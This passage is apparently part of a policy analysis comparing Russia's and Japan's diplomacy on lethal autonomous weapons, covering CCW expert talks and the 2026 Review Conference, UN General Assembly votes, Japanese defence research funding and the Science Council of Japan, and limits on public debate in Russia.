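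The definition is oddly wide in one respect, since a self-driving supply truck also carries out a support mission. It is also hard to reconcile with Russia's position in the same paper that operators should monitor these weapons continuously and be able to stop them in an emergency. A weapon monitored this way involves an operator, so it does not meet the definition.

Russian diplomats have changed their argument for delay. In 2017 they told the expert group that no working examples of autonomous weapons existed, which is hard to repeat now that Russia has the V2U drone. In its 2026 paper on military AI, Russia argued that discussing restrictions would be premature until states agree on terms, including what "AI" means. Russia could use this argument for much longer, because any one state can withhold its agreement to a definition.

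### Existing law and national methods of control

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as Japan and nearly every other state accept. Under that law, a commander may not use such a weapon indiscriminately or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and a state must review the weapon before adopting it. Russia concludes that states only need to apply these rules faithfully.

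The dispute is over whether such general duties are precise enough. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for enemy trucks for an hour. The law requires him to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how large an area or how long a search he may leave to software. A new protocol could set such limits. According to Jurist, a legal news service, most governments at the November conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia can fairly reply that general duties have worked for many new weapons. But states have still added specific bans when they wanted clearer rules, and Russia is a party to one of them, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers.

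Russia also denies that "the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience" can by themselves justify a ban. The wording goes back to a clause that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the 1899 Hague conference.

Russia agrees that people must keep control of weapons but rejects any common standard for it. It says the phrase "meaningful human control" has no real connection with law and only politicises the talks. It wants each state to choose its own methods of control, and lists eight. The table applies these to the V2U drones without modems that Ukrainian specialists recovered in late 2025.

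| Russia's method of control | Could a V2U without a modem satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Greater reliability and tolerance of faults | Possibly, but no test results are public |
| Limits on types of target | Possibly, through the list of objects its software looks for |
| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | Partly, through its battery and planned route |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | Not by an operator, once it is in the air |
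| Tests in real operating conditions | Possibly |
| Use only by people trained on the system | Possibly |
| Control over production | Possibly |
| Control over sorting and disposal | Possibly |

Russia presents these methods of control as options, so a weapon could still qualify without meeting all of them. Some of the methods have little to do with an attack. For example, a factory inspector who checks circuit boards would be exercising control under this list, even without knowing anything about the target.

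But Russia also wrote, separately from the list, that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. Nobody can do either to a drone that has no receiver. If the Ukrainian findings are right, Russian forces have used such a drone, which falls short of the loose standard Russia proposed unless Russia counts the drone's own computer as the higher-level system.

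### Russia's preference for the CCW

Russia considers the CCW the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons because it balances humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and says that moving the discussion to any other forum would be counterproductive. Russian diplomats repeated this at the General Assembly in October 2025, according to the Lieber Institute.

Russia has a good argument for preferring the CCW. Rules that the main military powers reject would not cover most of the weapons, and Japan makes the same point. But the CCW also suits Russia because it can block any decision there, while in the General Assembly it has lost every vote on autonomous weapons by nearly 150 votes or more.

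Russia takes a similar position on military AI in general. It would give the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members but can only make recommendations, and leave autonomous weapons to the CCW experts. Other states could not adopt a binding rule over Russia's objection in either forum.

### Japan's papers of 2019 and 2024

In March 2019 Japan told the CCW experts that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons and that meaningful human control was essential for weapons that kill. It did not propose a treaty, and it wanted any rules limited to lethal systems so that they would not hold back civilian research.

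Five years later, Japan (2024) repeated the pledge in a longer paper for the UN, but now described the human role as "human involvement" and "an appropriate level of human judgment". It said that what counts as "meaningful" may vary with the weapon and the circumstances. American officials prefer to speak of appropriate human judgment and have long resisted the phrase "meaningful human control".

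Between the two papers, Japan drafted texts with the United States. In 2022 the two countries joined Australia, Britain, Canada and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices. In March 2023 the same six proposed draft articles, and Poland joined them that May. Japan took its 2024 description of the weapon, which lists identifying, selecting and engaging a target as three separate functions, from these articles. This is good evidence that working with the United States influenced Japan's wording, though the other countries may have influenced it too.

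The draft articles would bar weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, such as those designed to attack civilians, and would have states limit other weapons by target type, duration, area and scale. The ban would add little because using such weapons is already illegal.

In its own paper, Japan went further and wrote that states should not permit the development or use of lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It acknowledged that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement. Japan was proposing a limit that existing law does not clearly contain, which Russia has never done. The limit is narrow, though, because the wording might not cover a weapon whose commander has set only its area and target type.

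Japan gave practical reasons for this limit. Fully autonomous lethal weapons might harm civilians by behaving in ways their users did not intend, and it could be hard to find a person responsible. Japan wrote that, "at least in the present moment", such weapons have not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with the law. This qualification leaves room for Japan to change its position if the software improves, and would be unnecessary if Japan believed that machines must never decide to kill. The paper did not mention Article 9 or Japan's wartime past.

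Japan argued that weapons with some autonomous functions and a human chain of command can reduce mistakes and save manpower, with "significant benefits for security". This ties the labour explanation more closely to weapons than the defence ministry's personnel paper does. But Japan did not argue that a shortage of soldiers justifies weapons that operate without human involvement.

### Effective rules and binding rules

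Japan wrote that the talks need to produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations. It also called for universal rules that technologically advanced states help to write.

日本時事新聞 defends the government's position on the grounds that a binding protocol, even one accepted by 100 states, would limit Japan's drones and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out. If China, the country Japan most fears, instead endorsed a voluntary code, Japan could at least point to that promise.

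China could endorse a voluntary code and then ignore it, and Japan might not find out, because autonomy is hard to detect from outside. A government that mainly wanted to restrain China would seek inspections or at least a duty to report, but Japan proposed only voluntary sharing of good practices. Its position seems better suited to keeping its own options open than to restraining China.

Japan has not always insisted that the great powers take part in weapons treaties. It joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Japan (2025) noted in a working paper for that year's CCW meeting that it was presiding over the mine treaty's annual meeting.

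The alliance explanation does not fit these earlier choices well, because Japan gave up weapons that its ally kept. The cultural explanation fits them better, but it is then unclear why the same habits have not led Japan to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that Japan now sees a much stronger China and expects drones to help defend its islands. Japan may also find it easier to join a treaty that others have written than to demand one.

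### Voluntary declarations and the REAIM summits

Japan has been much more willing to endorse voluntary texts. In 2023 it endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had launched that year. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

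The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024. Japan (2025) strongly supported the American declaration and the results of the summits, and hoped that more states would join.

At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 governments present endorsed the final text. The United States and China did not, and it is unclear whether Japan did. If Japan endorsed it, its support for voluntary texts like this one would not depend on American leadership.

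In its 2025 paper, Japan also welcomed a promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. It called on other nuclear powers, which in practice include Russia and China, to do the same. This passage, about nuclear weapons rather than drones, is the closest Japan's AI diplomacy comes to invoking the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

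Russia describes the REAIM summits as "destructive". In its 2026 paper, it accuses a narrow group of countries of drafting standards that they would later impose on everyone else. It argues that the word "responsible" is subjective and would leave those countries free to act while holding back others they consider undesirable.

Some of Russia's objections are hard to reconcile with its own proposals. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss reliability as a way to prevent malfunctions, because the concept is subjective. But the same paper puts greater reliability first among Russia's methods of human control. Russia's list also includes switching a weapon off, as does the American declaration. Russia therefore objects at least partly to who wrote the rules.

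### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on them in December. The first three rows below give the votes of the full Assembly.

| Text | Main request | For–against–abstaining | Russia | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | States' views and a report by the Secretary-General | 152–4–11 | Against | For | For |
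| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166–3–15 | Against | For | For |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Completion of the CCW experts' draft, with negotiations in view | 164–6–7 | Against | For | Against |
| First Committee draft, 29 October 2026 | A move to negotiations by the CCW parties | 163–5–9 | Against | Not against | Against |

In the October 2026 vote, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the draft and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. The newspaper does not report Japan's vote. Japan was not among the countries opposed and, given its record, most likely voted in favour.

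Russia was already voting against the resolution when it only asked states for their opinions. A request for opinions could not limit any weapon, so Russia was opposing the Assembly's involvement as well as possible rules. If Russia had only wanted to keep its options open, it could have abstained, as China did.

The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one in 2025, while Japan voted for all three. This is a rare test of the alliance explanation, which predicts that Japan will shift after the United States does. Japan's 2025 vote shows that it does not simply copy American votes. The test is mild, however, because the resolution was non-binding and certain to pass, so Japan risked little by disagreeing with its ally.

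### The experts' report of September 2026

The substantive bargaining took place in the CCW's expert group. Automated Decision Research reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin. Two months later, in its paper for the annual CCW meeting, Japan again asked for effective rules and promised to help the group finish its work, but did not call for negotiations.

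The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Besides the working definition and the practical limits on use, the delegations agreed to call for measures against biased data and against operators' excessive trust in machines. They also stated that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The definition suited Japan because it includes all three functions Japan had wanted. Russia had opposed defining the weapons by their functions alone but did not block this definition, perhaps because it covers only weapons that can kill, as Russia had wanted.

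Delegations could not agree on what to prohibit. In a paper that 日本時事新聞 summarizes, the ICRC complained that the experts had done little more than reaffirm general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was dropped from the final report. Løvold, who writes for a group that wants a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down and blames American and Russian objections.

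Japan was more pleased with the report. In *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, Ichikawa (2026) called it a "remarkable outcome" on 7 September. She wanted "substantive discussions" to continue in the CCW and lead to rules that could gain consensus. She said Japan would make every effort towards universal rules, but she did not ask for negotiations or a binding text.

### The dispute over the agenda

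Two smaller CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and one on mines and booby traps, were held on 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the Review Conference. Russia would not accept the agendas unless the other states restricted when observers could speak, and both meetings ended without adopting one.

*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak in one slot at the end of the day and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland replied that this would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States also objected to Russia's terms.

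Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that Russian objections to observers had already forced the 2023 annual meeting into informal session, with the outcome settled behind closed doors. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the same thing happened a year later. Although Russia defends the CCW as the best forum for this subject, the CCW has struggled to hold a formal meeting, largely because of Russia.

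When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure that week. They could not formally review how the convention was working, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration because they disagreed about it. They still negotiated over the experts' next mandate, much of the time in private.

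### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments came to the conference with very different ideas of what the experts should do next. The table compares these ideas with the decision, based on 日本時事新聞's account of the conference papers.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
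| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Mandate proposed in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could put a non-binding document into practice at once and update it as technology changed, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also thought that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

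Early in the week, according to Løvold, a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on, and the text included alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday afternoon the proposal changed to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. The majority then gave way, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropping that presumption.

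At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen said that the experts would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorized him to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

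Løvold is an advocate, and he relied partly on what diplomats told him about closed meetings. The final document does not name the states that objected. But the adopted wording matches his account, and ABC News also reports that campaigners blamed Russia above all.

The American role is harder to judge. Løvold writes that American and Russian diplomats both weakened the text, but attributes the last objections to Russia alone. While Russia refused, the United States did not have to show whether it would have blocked negotiations by itself. It did not get everything it wanted, since the decision does not rule out a binding protocol and sets a much earlier deadline than it had sought.

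The change of verb matters less for the drafting than for what happens afterwards. Under the previous mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces, the experts were to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. They now have to write the instrument itself, which is some progress. But states that agree to elaborate an instrument have accepted only that they will write a text, whereas agreeing to negotiate a protocol would mean accepting that they are working towards law.

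The experts will meet for the first time under the new mandate from 1 to 5 March 2027, and again from 30 August to 3 September. In 2028 they have to recommend whether the parties should adopt their text as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate.

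### Japan's unrecorded position at the conference

Japan took part, but 日本時事新聞 could find no published document that shows what Japan said. It is therefore unknown whether Japan supported the protocol proposal, opposed it or stayed out of the argument. UN transcripts may show what Japanese diplomats said in open session, but they would not show whether the diplomats resisted the change to "elaborate", because the final bargaining took place in private.

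According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organizations that want a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even if Japan is on that list, it may only be open to negotiations, which is a much weaker commitment than asking for them.

Ichikawa's statement of 7 September is the best available guide to Japan's position. The outcome gave her most of what she had asked for: the talks continue in the CCW, they build on the experts' report, and all 128 parties remain involved. Japan could also have accepted a mandate to negotiate, since a protocol agreed by consensus would have had the major powers' support, but nothing in its papers suggests that it would have pushed hard for such a mandate.

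If Japan voted for the October resolution, it publicly supported moving to negotiations three weeks before the conference. A government can vote this way to please its public and its partners, knowing that other states will block negotiations. What Japan said about negotiations in the closed meetings would be better evidence of its restraint than the vote.

### Great-power identity or a free hand

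Anna Nadibaidze, whose 2022 article is the most detailed study of the subject, thinks that wanting no limits on its weapons only partly explains Russia's conduct. She read Russia's papers to the CCW and listened to recordings of its delegates from 2014 to March 2022. In both she found two ideas that are part of Russia's view of itself as a great power: that the world has several centres of power, and that Russia deserves an equal say with the others.

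Nadibaidze sees the first idea in Russia's repeated warnings against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit a particular group of states, and in its insistence that each state decide how to keep human control. She sees the second in Russia's demands that any definition take account of everyone's interests. She argues that Russian leaders' beliefs about their country shape what they take its interests to be, but she does not claim that identity strictly causes the policy or that military interests are unimportant.

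Her main objection to the simpler explanation is that Russia trails the United States and China in AI, so self-interest alone should have led it to favour some limits that would slow the race. But a country that is behind gains from a rule only if its rivals obey it, and Russian officials have little reason to trust their rivals to do so when autonomy is so hard to detect. Since 2022 Russia has also been fighting a war in which autonomy helps drones withstand jamming. A Russian government could refuse a treaty for these reasons even if it cared nothing for status.

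Her reading of the language has another problem. When Russia complains that others want standards that would constrain it and not them, it is asking for equal treatment, but it is also protecting its weapons. A government that only wanted to avoid limits on its weapons would have good reason to make the same complaint. Russia's conduct is therefore a better test than its speeches, and some of that conduct came after her study.

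Events in the last hours of the Review Conference support the simpler explanation. If Løvold is right, the Russian delegation rejected the wording that could have led to limits and accepted the text once that wording was removed. It had also let the September report pass after the experts failed to agree on prohibitions, even though a Dutch chair had drafted it. A government concerned mainly with status might have cared more about who drafted it.

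The fight over observers suggests the opposite. Russia could have blocked a treaty without it by rejecting the word "negotiate". The fight also wrecked meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where autonomous weapons were not the issue. A delegation that resents public criticism from the European Union, and expects other states to respect its standing, has a reason to behave like this. The war is also part of the explanation, because the European Union was criticizing it. Russia may have welcomed the delay, but it had been making similar demands since at least 2023, when nobody was close to agreeing on a treaty.

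Russia's hostility to voluntary rules also supports Nadibaidze's argument. She records that Russia opposed even a code of conduct, which could not have legally limited its weapons. It could also have endorsed the REAIM texts and ignored them. One objection is that voluntary standards sometimes become law, so a careful government resists them early. But the United States endorsed the Seoul summit's text and still opposes a treaty, which suggests that a state can keep its freedom to act without treating voluntary rules as an attack.

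Russia's wish to avoid limits on its weapons therefore best explains why it refuses negotiations, and identity helps to explain why it also fights over speaking slots and non-binding texts. Work under the new mandate could make it easier to tell these two motives apart. In 2027 the experts could draft a voluntary text made up largely of measures that Russia itself has listed, such as realistic tests, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off. If Russia only wants to avoid limits, it should let that text pass. A refusal would suggest that Russia cares a good deal about who writes the rules.

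## Debate among scientists, politicians and soldiers

Few people in Japan or Russia have argued in public about whether a machine may choose its target. Japanese scientists who object to weapons research mostly oppose military work of any kind. Japan's national academy has opposed research for military purposes since 1950, but universities sent the defence ministry 291 applications for research grants in 2026, more than twice as many as the year before. In Russia, anyone who publicly opposes the war risks prison. Volunteers and pro-war bloggers can still complain that the army's drones don't work, and bad equipment is the bloggers' main objection.

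### Japanese scientists and military money

The Science Council of Japan, the national academy, was founded in 1949. In 1950, out of remorse for scientists' work during the war, it expressed its "firm determination" that scientists would never do research for military purposes (The Japan Times, 2017). Japan had no armed forces at the time, so the Council's members gave up little by making this promise. The Council renewed it in 1967, after news broke that the US military had given the Physical Society of Japan money for an international conference.

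In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund basic research that might later help it develop equipment. The budget grew from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥11 billion in 2017, and the Science Council of Japan had to decide whether its two old promises still held. Its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both. The Council's main complaint was that ministry officials, not outside experts, followed the progress of each project. It feared that these officials would steer the research or keep results secret. The Council did not tell scientists to refuse the money, but it asked each university to set up its own technical and ethical review of proposals that might serve military research.

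Japan's Ministry of Defense promises that outside experts choose the projects, that its staff do not interfere in the content and that researchers may publish freely. The Council's complaint can still be true, because officials can monitor a project that experts chose. The two sides disagree about whether officials who monitor research their ministry funds can influence it without giving orders.

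University applications fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016, and to roughly ten a year by 2020. The steepest fall came before the 2017 statement, so the statement probably strengthened an existing reluctance. In 2018, Hokkaido University gave up a grant it had already won.

That reluctance has weakened quickly. In October 2026 Japan's Ministry of Defense announced 47 winning projects from 560 applications. It had received 340 applications in 2025 and around 100 in most years before 2024. Universities lead 30 of the projects, and eleven universities, including Osaka and Keio, won for the first time. *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the programme a military mobilisation that deceives researchers.

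Budget growth cannot explain the increase, since the ¥12.9 billion for 2026 is only 17% more than in 2017. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) points to universities' financial problems and a more dangerous world. The Council's position also softened. In July 2022 its president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote that research could no longer be divided simply into "dual-use" (useful to both civilians and armed forces) and everything else. Misato Matsuoka, a scholar at Teikyo University, also dates the change to 2022, in comments to the South China Morning Post that the Russian state outlet Vesti relayed.

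The ministry also changed its terms in 2025, adding a type of grant for research that scientists direct themselves. Of the 47 projects in 2026, 14 are of this type. The change looks like a response to the Council's complaint about control, though the ministry may simply have wanted more applicants.

According to *Akahata*, the science plan that Japan's cabinet adopted in March 2026 treats science and technology as an indispensable basis for national security. The South Korean news agency Newspim reports that the government wants to open defence research centres at universities and national institutes by fiscal 2031, with AI among their subjects.

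The grants provide little information about autonomous weapons in particular. Japan's Ministry of Defense included AI, the control of several unmanned vehicles at once, and navigation without outside signals in its draft list of 23 themes for 2026. All three could help a drone attack despite jamming. But 24 of the 47 winning projects are in medicine, materials or energy.

Nagoya University won a grant for communications research, although its Peace Charter of 1987 rejects research for war. Chinese state television covered a protest in the city, where an emeritus professor, Junosuke Yasukawa, complained that even the charter omitted the university's own part in the war. Chinese and Russian state media have an interest in showing Japan as militaristic, but the protesters' objection is an old one in Japanese universities.

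### The reorganisation of the Science Council

Relations between the Council and the government had been bad since 2020, when the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the scholars it had nominated as members. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state organisation into a special public corporation. The Japan Times reports that the governing parties and Nippon Ishin, then in opposition, voted for it. According to Japanese Law Translation, a government site, from 1 October 2026 the Council evaluates its own work each year, and a committee in the Cabinet Office gives its opinion on the methods and results.

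Six former presidents of the Council protested, two of whom, Takashi Onishi and Juichi Yamagiwa, had sat on the committee behind the 2017 statement. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party publication, objects that the prime minister will appoint the people who audit and evaluate the Council. The president at the time of the law, Mitsuishi (2025), was more conciliatory and promised reform and good communication with the government.

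The right to give opinions does not include the power to give orders, and these terms do not forbid the Council to criticise military research. It could still become more careful if its members expect a critical statement to count against them in an evaluation. The new body is two months old and has no record to judge yet. The reorganisation began too late to explain the 2026 applications, which the ministry had to receive and assess before it announced the winners on 20 October.

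The scientists' opposition matters less for autonomy in weapons than its long history suggests. The Council objected to all military research, whether on drones that an operator steers or on drones that choose their own targets. Scientists' reluctance may have slowed Japanese work on both, but it cannot explain why the ministry rules out only drones that choose their own targets. The ministry can also bypass the universities by buying foreign drones or hiring companies. In November 2026 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models, opened a defence-related unit, according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026).

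### Komeito and the debate in parliament

Akimoto found that autonomous weapons first came up in the Diet, Japan's parliament, in April 2015, when Kazuyuki Hamada, of a small right-wing party, asked how the government would deal with them. Japan's ambassador, Toshio Sano, had already told a meeting in Geneva in May 2014 that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons. Pressure from the Diet therefore cannot have produced the pledge, though it may have made the pledge harder to drop.

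According to Akimoto, legislators of all parties supported prohibition or regulation out of antiwar feeling, while the government weighed national interests. Officials worried that a treaty would hold back civilian robotics and Japan's competitiveness. They also wanted AI for defence. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister and air force officer, argued that a country with a falling population needed it. Akimoto also cites the American alliance as a reason for the government's caution.

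Akimoto's evidence shows a narrow debate. He describes eight exchanges between 2015 and 2019, involving six legislators, and in some of them the legislator mainly asked what the government's position was. The clearest demand for a binding rule came in December 2017, when Kuniko Inoguchi, a member of the governing Liberal Democratic Party and a former disarmament ambassador, asked for a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Akimoto is also an advocate. His article in The Diplomat, *Clash of Killer Robots*, argues that Japan has a responsibility to lead talks on legal regulation because of its militarist past, its constitution and the atomic bombings.

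Komeito was the most persistent party. It draws its support from the lay Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai and was the LDP's coalition partner from 1999. Its members account for four of the eight exchanges, including three by Kiyohiko Toyama, who wanted legal regulation before anyone had finished building such a weapon. In March 2019 a Komeito team proposed to the foreign minister, Taro Kono, that Japan lead the way to an international agreement, such as a non-binding political declaration or code of conduct.

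Ten days later Japan submitted a paper in Geneva that called for an agreed "outcome document". Komeito may have influenced the paper, but ten days is a short time to write one from scratch. The party is at least as likely to have asked for something it knew the Foreign Ministry could accept. Either way, the government could satisfy its partner without moving towards a treaty.

The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, a humanitarian group, and Human Rights Watch both helped to lead the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reminded the Japanese government that it had supported the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. It urged the government to help negotiate another treaty, on autonomous weapons, but the government did not change its position.

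Komeito left the coalition in October 2025, after Sanae Takaichi became leader of the LDP, mainly citing the LDP's handling of a political funding scandal. Nippon Ishin, which is much keener on defence, replaced it as the LDP's partner. The change allows a rough test of how much Komeito had mattered.

Komeito probably had a good deal of influence on arms exports. In 2024 it agreed to exports of a new fighter aircraft only on conditions, including a ban on selling the aircraft to countries at war. In April 2026 Takaichi's cabinet lifted most restrictions on arms exports, and *Akahata* reports that Japan may now sell lethal weapons even to countries in a conflict.

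Japan's position on autonomous weapons has not changed comparably. Japan voted for the UN resolution of December 2025, two months after Komeito left the government, and the ministry repeated its pledge in November 2026. The pledge evidently did not depend on Komeito, perhaps partly because it is narrow enough for a more hawkish government to keep it and still buy most of the drones it wants.

Japanese soldiers have taken little part in the public debate. The law restricts their political activity, and in 2008 the government dismissed the head of the air force, Toshio Tamogami, for an essay that denied Japan had been an aggressor in the Second World War. Motohiro Tsuchiya's chapter on Japan, in the collection by Borchert and colleagues, uses the book's common framework, which is better suited to describing the ministry's position than disputes outside it.

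### Religion, robot fiction and trust in machines

A popular explanation of Japan's attitude to AI is that its people trust machines for religious or cultural reasons. The roboticist Naho Kitano gave a careful version of this explanation in 2006. In Shinto, and in much everyday custom, a spirit can live in a tree, a doll or a tool, and people owe some respect to objects that have served them well. A robot then fits into existing relationships and does not seem a blasphemous copy of a human being. Popular fiction also has a friendly robot in Astro Boy, a child with a conscience whom Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s. Some owners of Sony's robot dogs have held Buddhist funerals for them.

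These habits are real, but there is little survey evidence that they make Japanese people unusually trusting of robots. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported a survey of 467 people from seven countries about their negative feelings towards robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online groups for owners of the robot dog, so the sample was not typical of the seven countries. But including so many robot owners should have made Japanese enthusiasm easier to find.

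*Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. It used a test that measures how quickly people sort pictures and words into pairs, on the theory that they are faster when they already associate the two ideas. Both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots, although the Japanese staff had much more experience of robots. University staff are an unusual sample, and such tests predict behaviour poorly, but the result is the opposite of what the popular explanation would predict.

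In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2017), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes how Japanese politicians and companies promoted robots as helpers for families and carers for the old, partly as an alternative to admitting more immigrants. If she is right, some of the friendliness toward robots that visitors take for ancient tradition comes from recent policy and advertising.

Even if Japanese people are fond of household robots, that would not tell us much about their views on armed ones. People judge a robot that carries medicine by whether it is useful and safe for them, whereas an armed robot exists to harm somebody. Japanese fiction gives no clear lesson either. Tetsujin 28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic, began as a secret weapon for the imperial army and obeys whoever holds its remote control, so the story can reasonably be read as a case for keeping such controls in safe hands.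 The war machines in the *Gundam* series mostly have human pilots.

Komeito and its Buddhist supporters have brought religion into Japan's debate, mainly to argue for restricting autonomous weapons. Japan was also slow to buy attack drones, which suggests that trust in machines has little effect on its defence policy.

### Who can speak in Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter against the war in the newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, and thousands signed it within days. On 4 March Putin signed a law that punishes "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. "Discrediting" the forces became a separate offence, also punishable by prison if repeated. The Justice Ministry declared the newspaper a "foreign agent" later that month. Meanwhile, the Russian Union of Rectors issued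 a letter supporting the invasion, signed by the heads of well over a hundred universities.

Campaigners also lost their base in Russia when the authorities closed the Moscow office of Human Rights Watch in April 2022. A Russian group arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons would now risk prosecution if it cited Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian civilians as evidence.

Supporters of the war can speak more freely than its opponents. Officers can dispute in military journals whether software is good enough, and war bloggers, some with hundreds of thousands of readers on Telegram, criticise commanders and equipment. In September 2024 two experienced drone operators, known as Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their unit. They had recorded a video blaming him. Bloggers were furious, and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered an inquiry.

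Even supporters of the war face limits on what they can say. Igor Girkin, a former commander of Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine, supported the war but insulted Putin over how he was running it. In January 2024 a court sentenced Girkin to four years in prison for extremism.

Volunteers who build drones have influence because the army needs what they make. *“Sovereign” Means Military*, from the independent Russian-language science site T-invariant, reports that volunteers and private donors at first paid for much of the drone effort, and that units often used drones against the wishes of field commanders. The volunteers won the argument over whether the army needed cheap drones, but they lost their independence when the ministry took control of the work. The ministry had a practical reason to do this, since as many as a third of the drones in large deliveries might fail to take off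 or crash immediately, but it was also prepared to disrupt suppliers in the middle of a war.

### AI companies and the ethics code

Russia's largest AI companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed the national AI ethics code in October 2021. Under the code, which covers only civilian systems, developers should not hand "responsible moral choice" to an AI system, and a human must always answer for the results. If these rules applied to weapons, a drone that picks its own targets would be hard to defend.

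Russia's civilian code excludes defence, so a Russian company can sign it and work on targeting software without breaking it. The exclusion does not prove that anyone planned autonomous weapons in 2021, because civilian codes in other countries often leave out defence too. Japan's Ministry of Defense, by contrast, adapted a civilian principle of human involvement for military use.

A public exchange about AI's dangers at the Valdai forum in November 2024 focused instead on foreign influence. According to T-invariant, Ruslan Yunusov, co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center, warned Putin that foreign chatbots were spreading "left-liberal agendas" among young Russians. Putin agreed that Russia needed "sovereign" AI and praised Sber and Yandex for their work on it.

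Russian universities are part of the military effort. T-invariant names the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO University in St Petersburg as leaders in research on drone swarms. At Moscow State University, Katerina Tikhonova, whom the site identifies as Putin's daughter, heads an AI institute and lists drones among its main applications. A scientist there who objected to military research, as the Science Council of Japan did, would be opposing the institution's leadership.

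Arkady Volozh, a founder of Yandex, was the best-known critic from the AI industry. Speaking from abroad in August 2023, when he no longer ran the company, he called the invasion "barbaric". He condemned the war as a whole and did not single out autonomous weapons.

### How little silence can show

No prominent movement of Russian engineers against autonomous weapons has appeared, but censorship makes this hard to interpret. Engineers who object might be far less likely to speak out under Russian law than in a free country.

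| Engineers who object | Chance that nobody speaks out in a free country | Chance that nobody speaks out under censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 97% |
| 600 | Almost zero | 74% |

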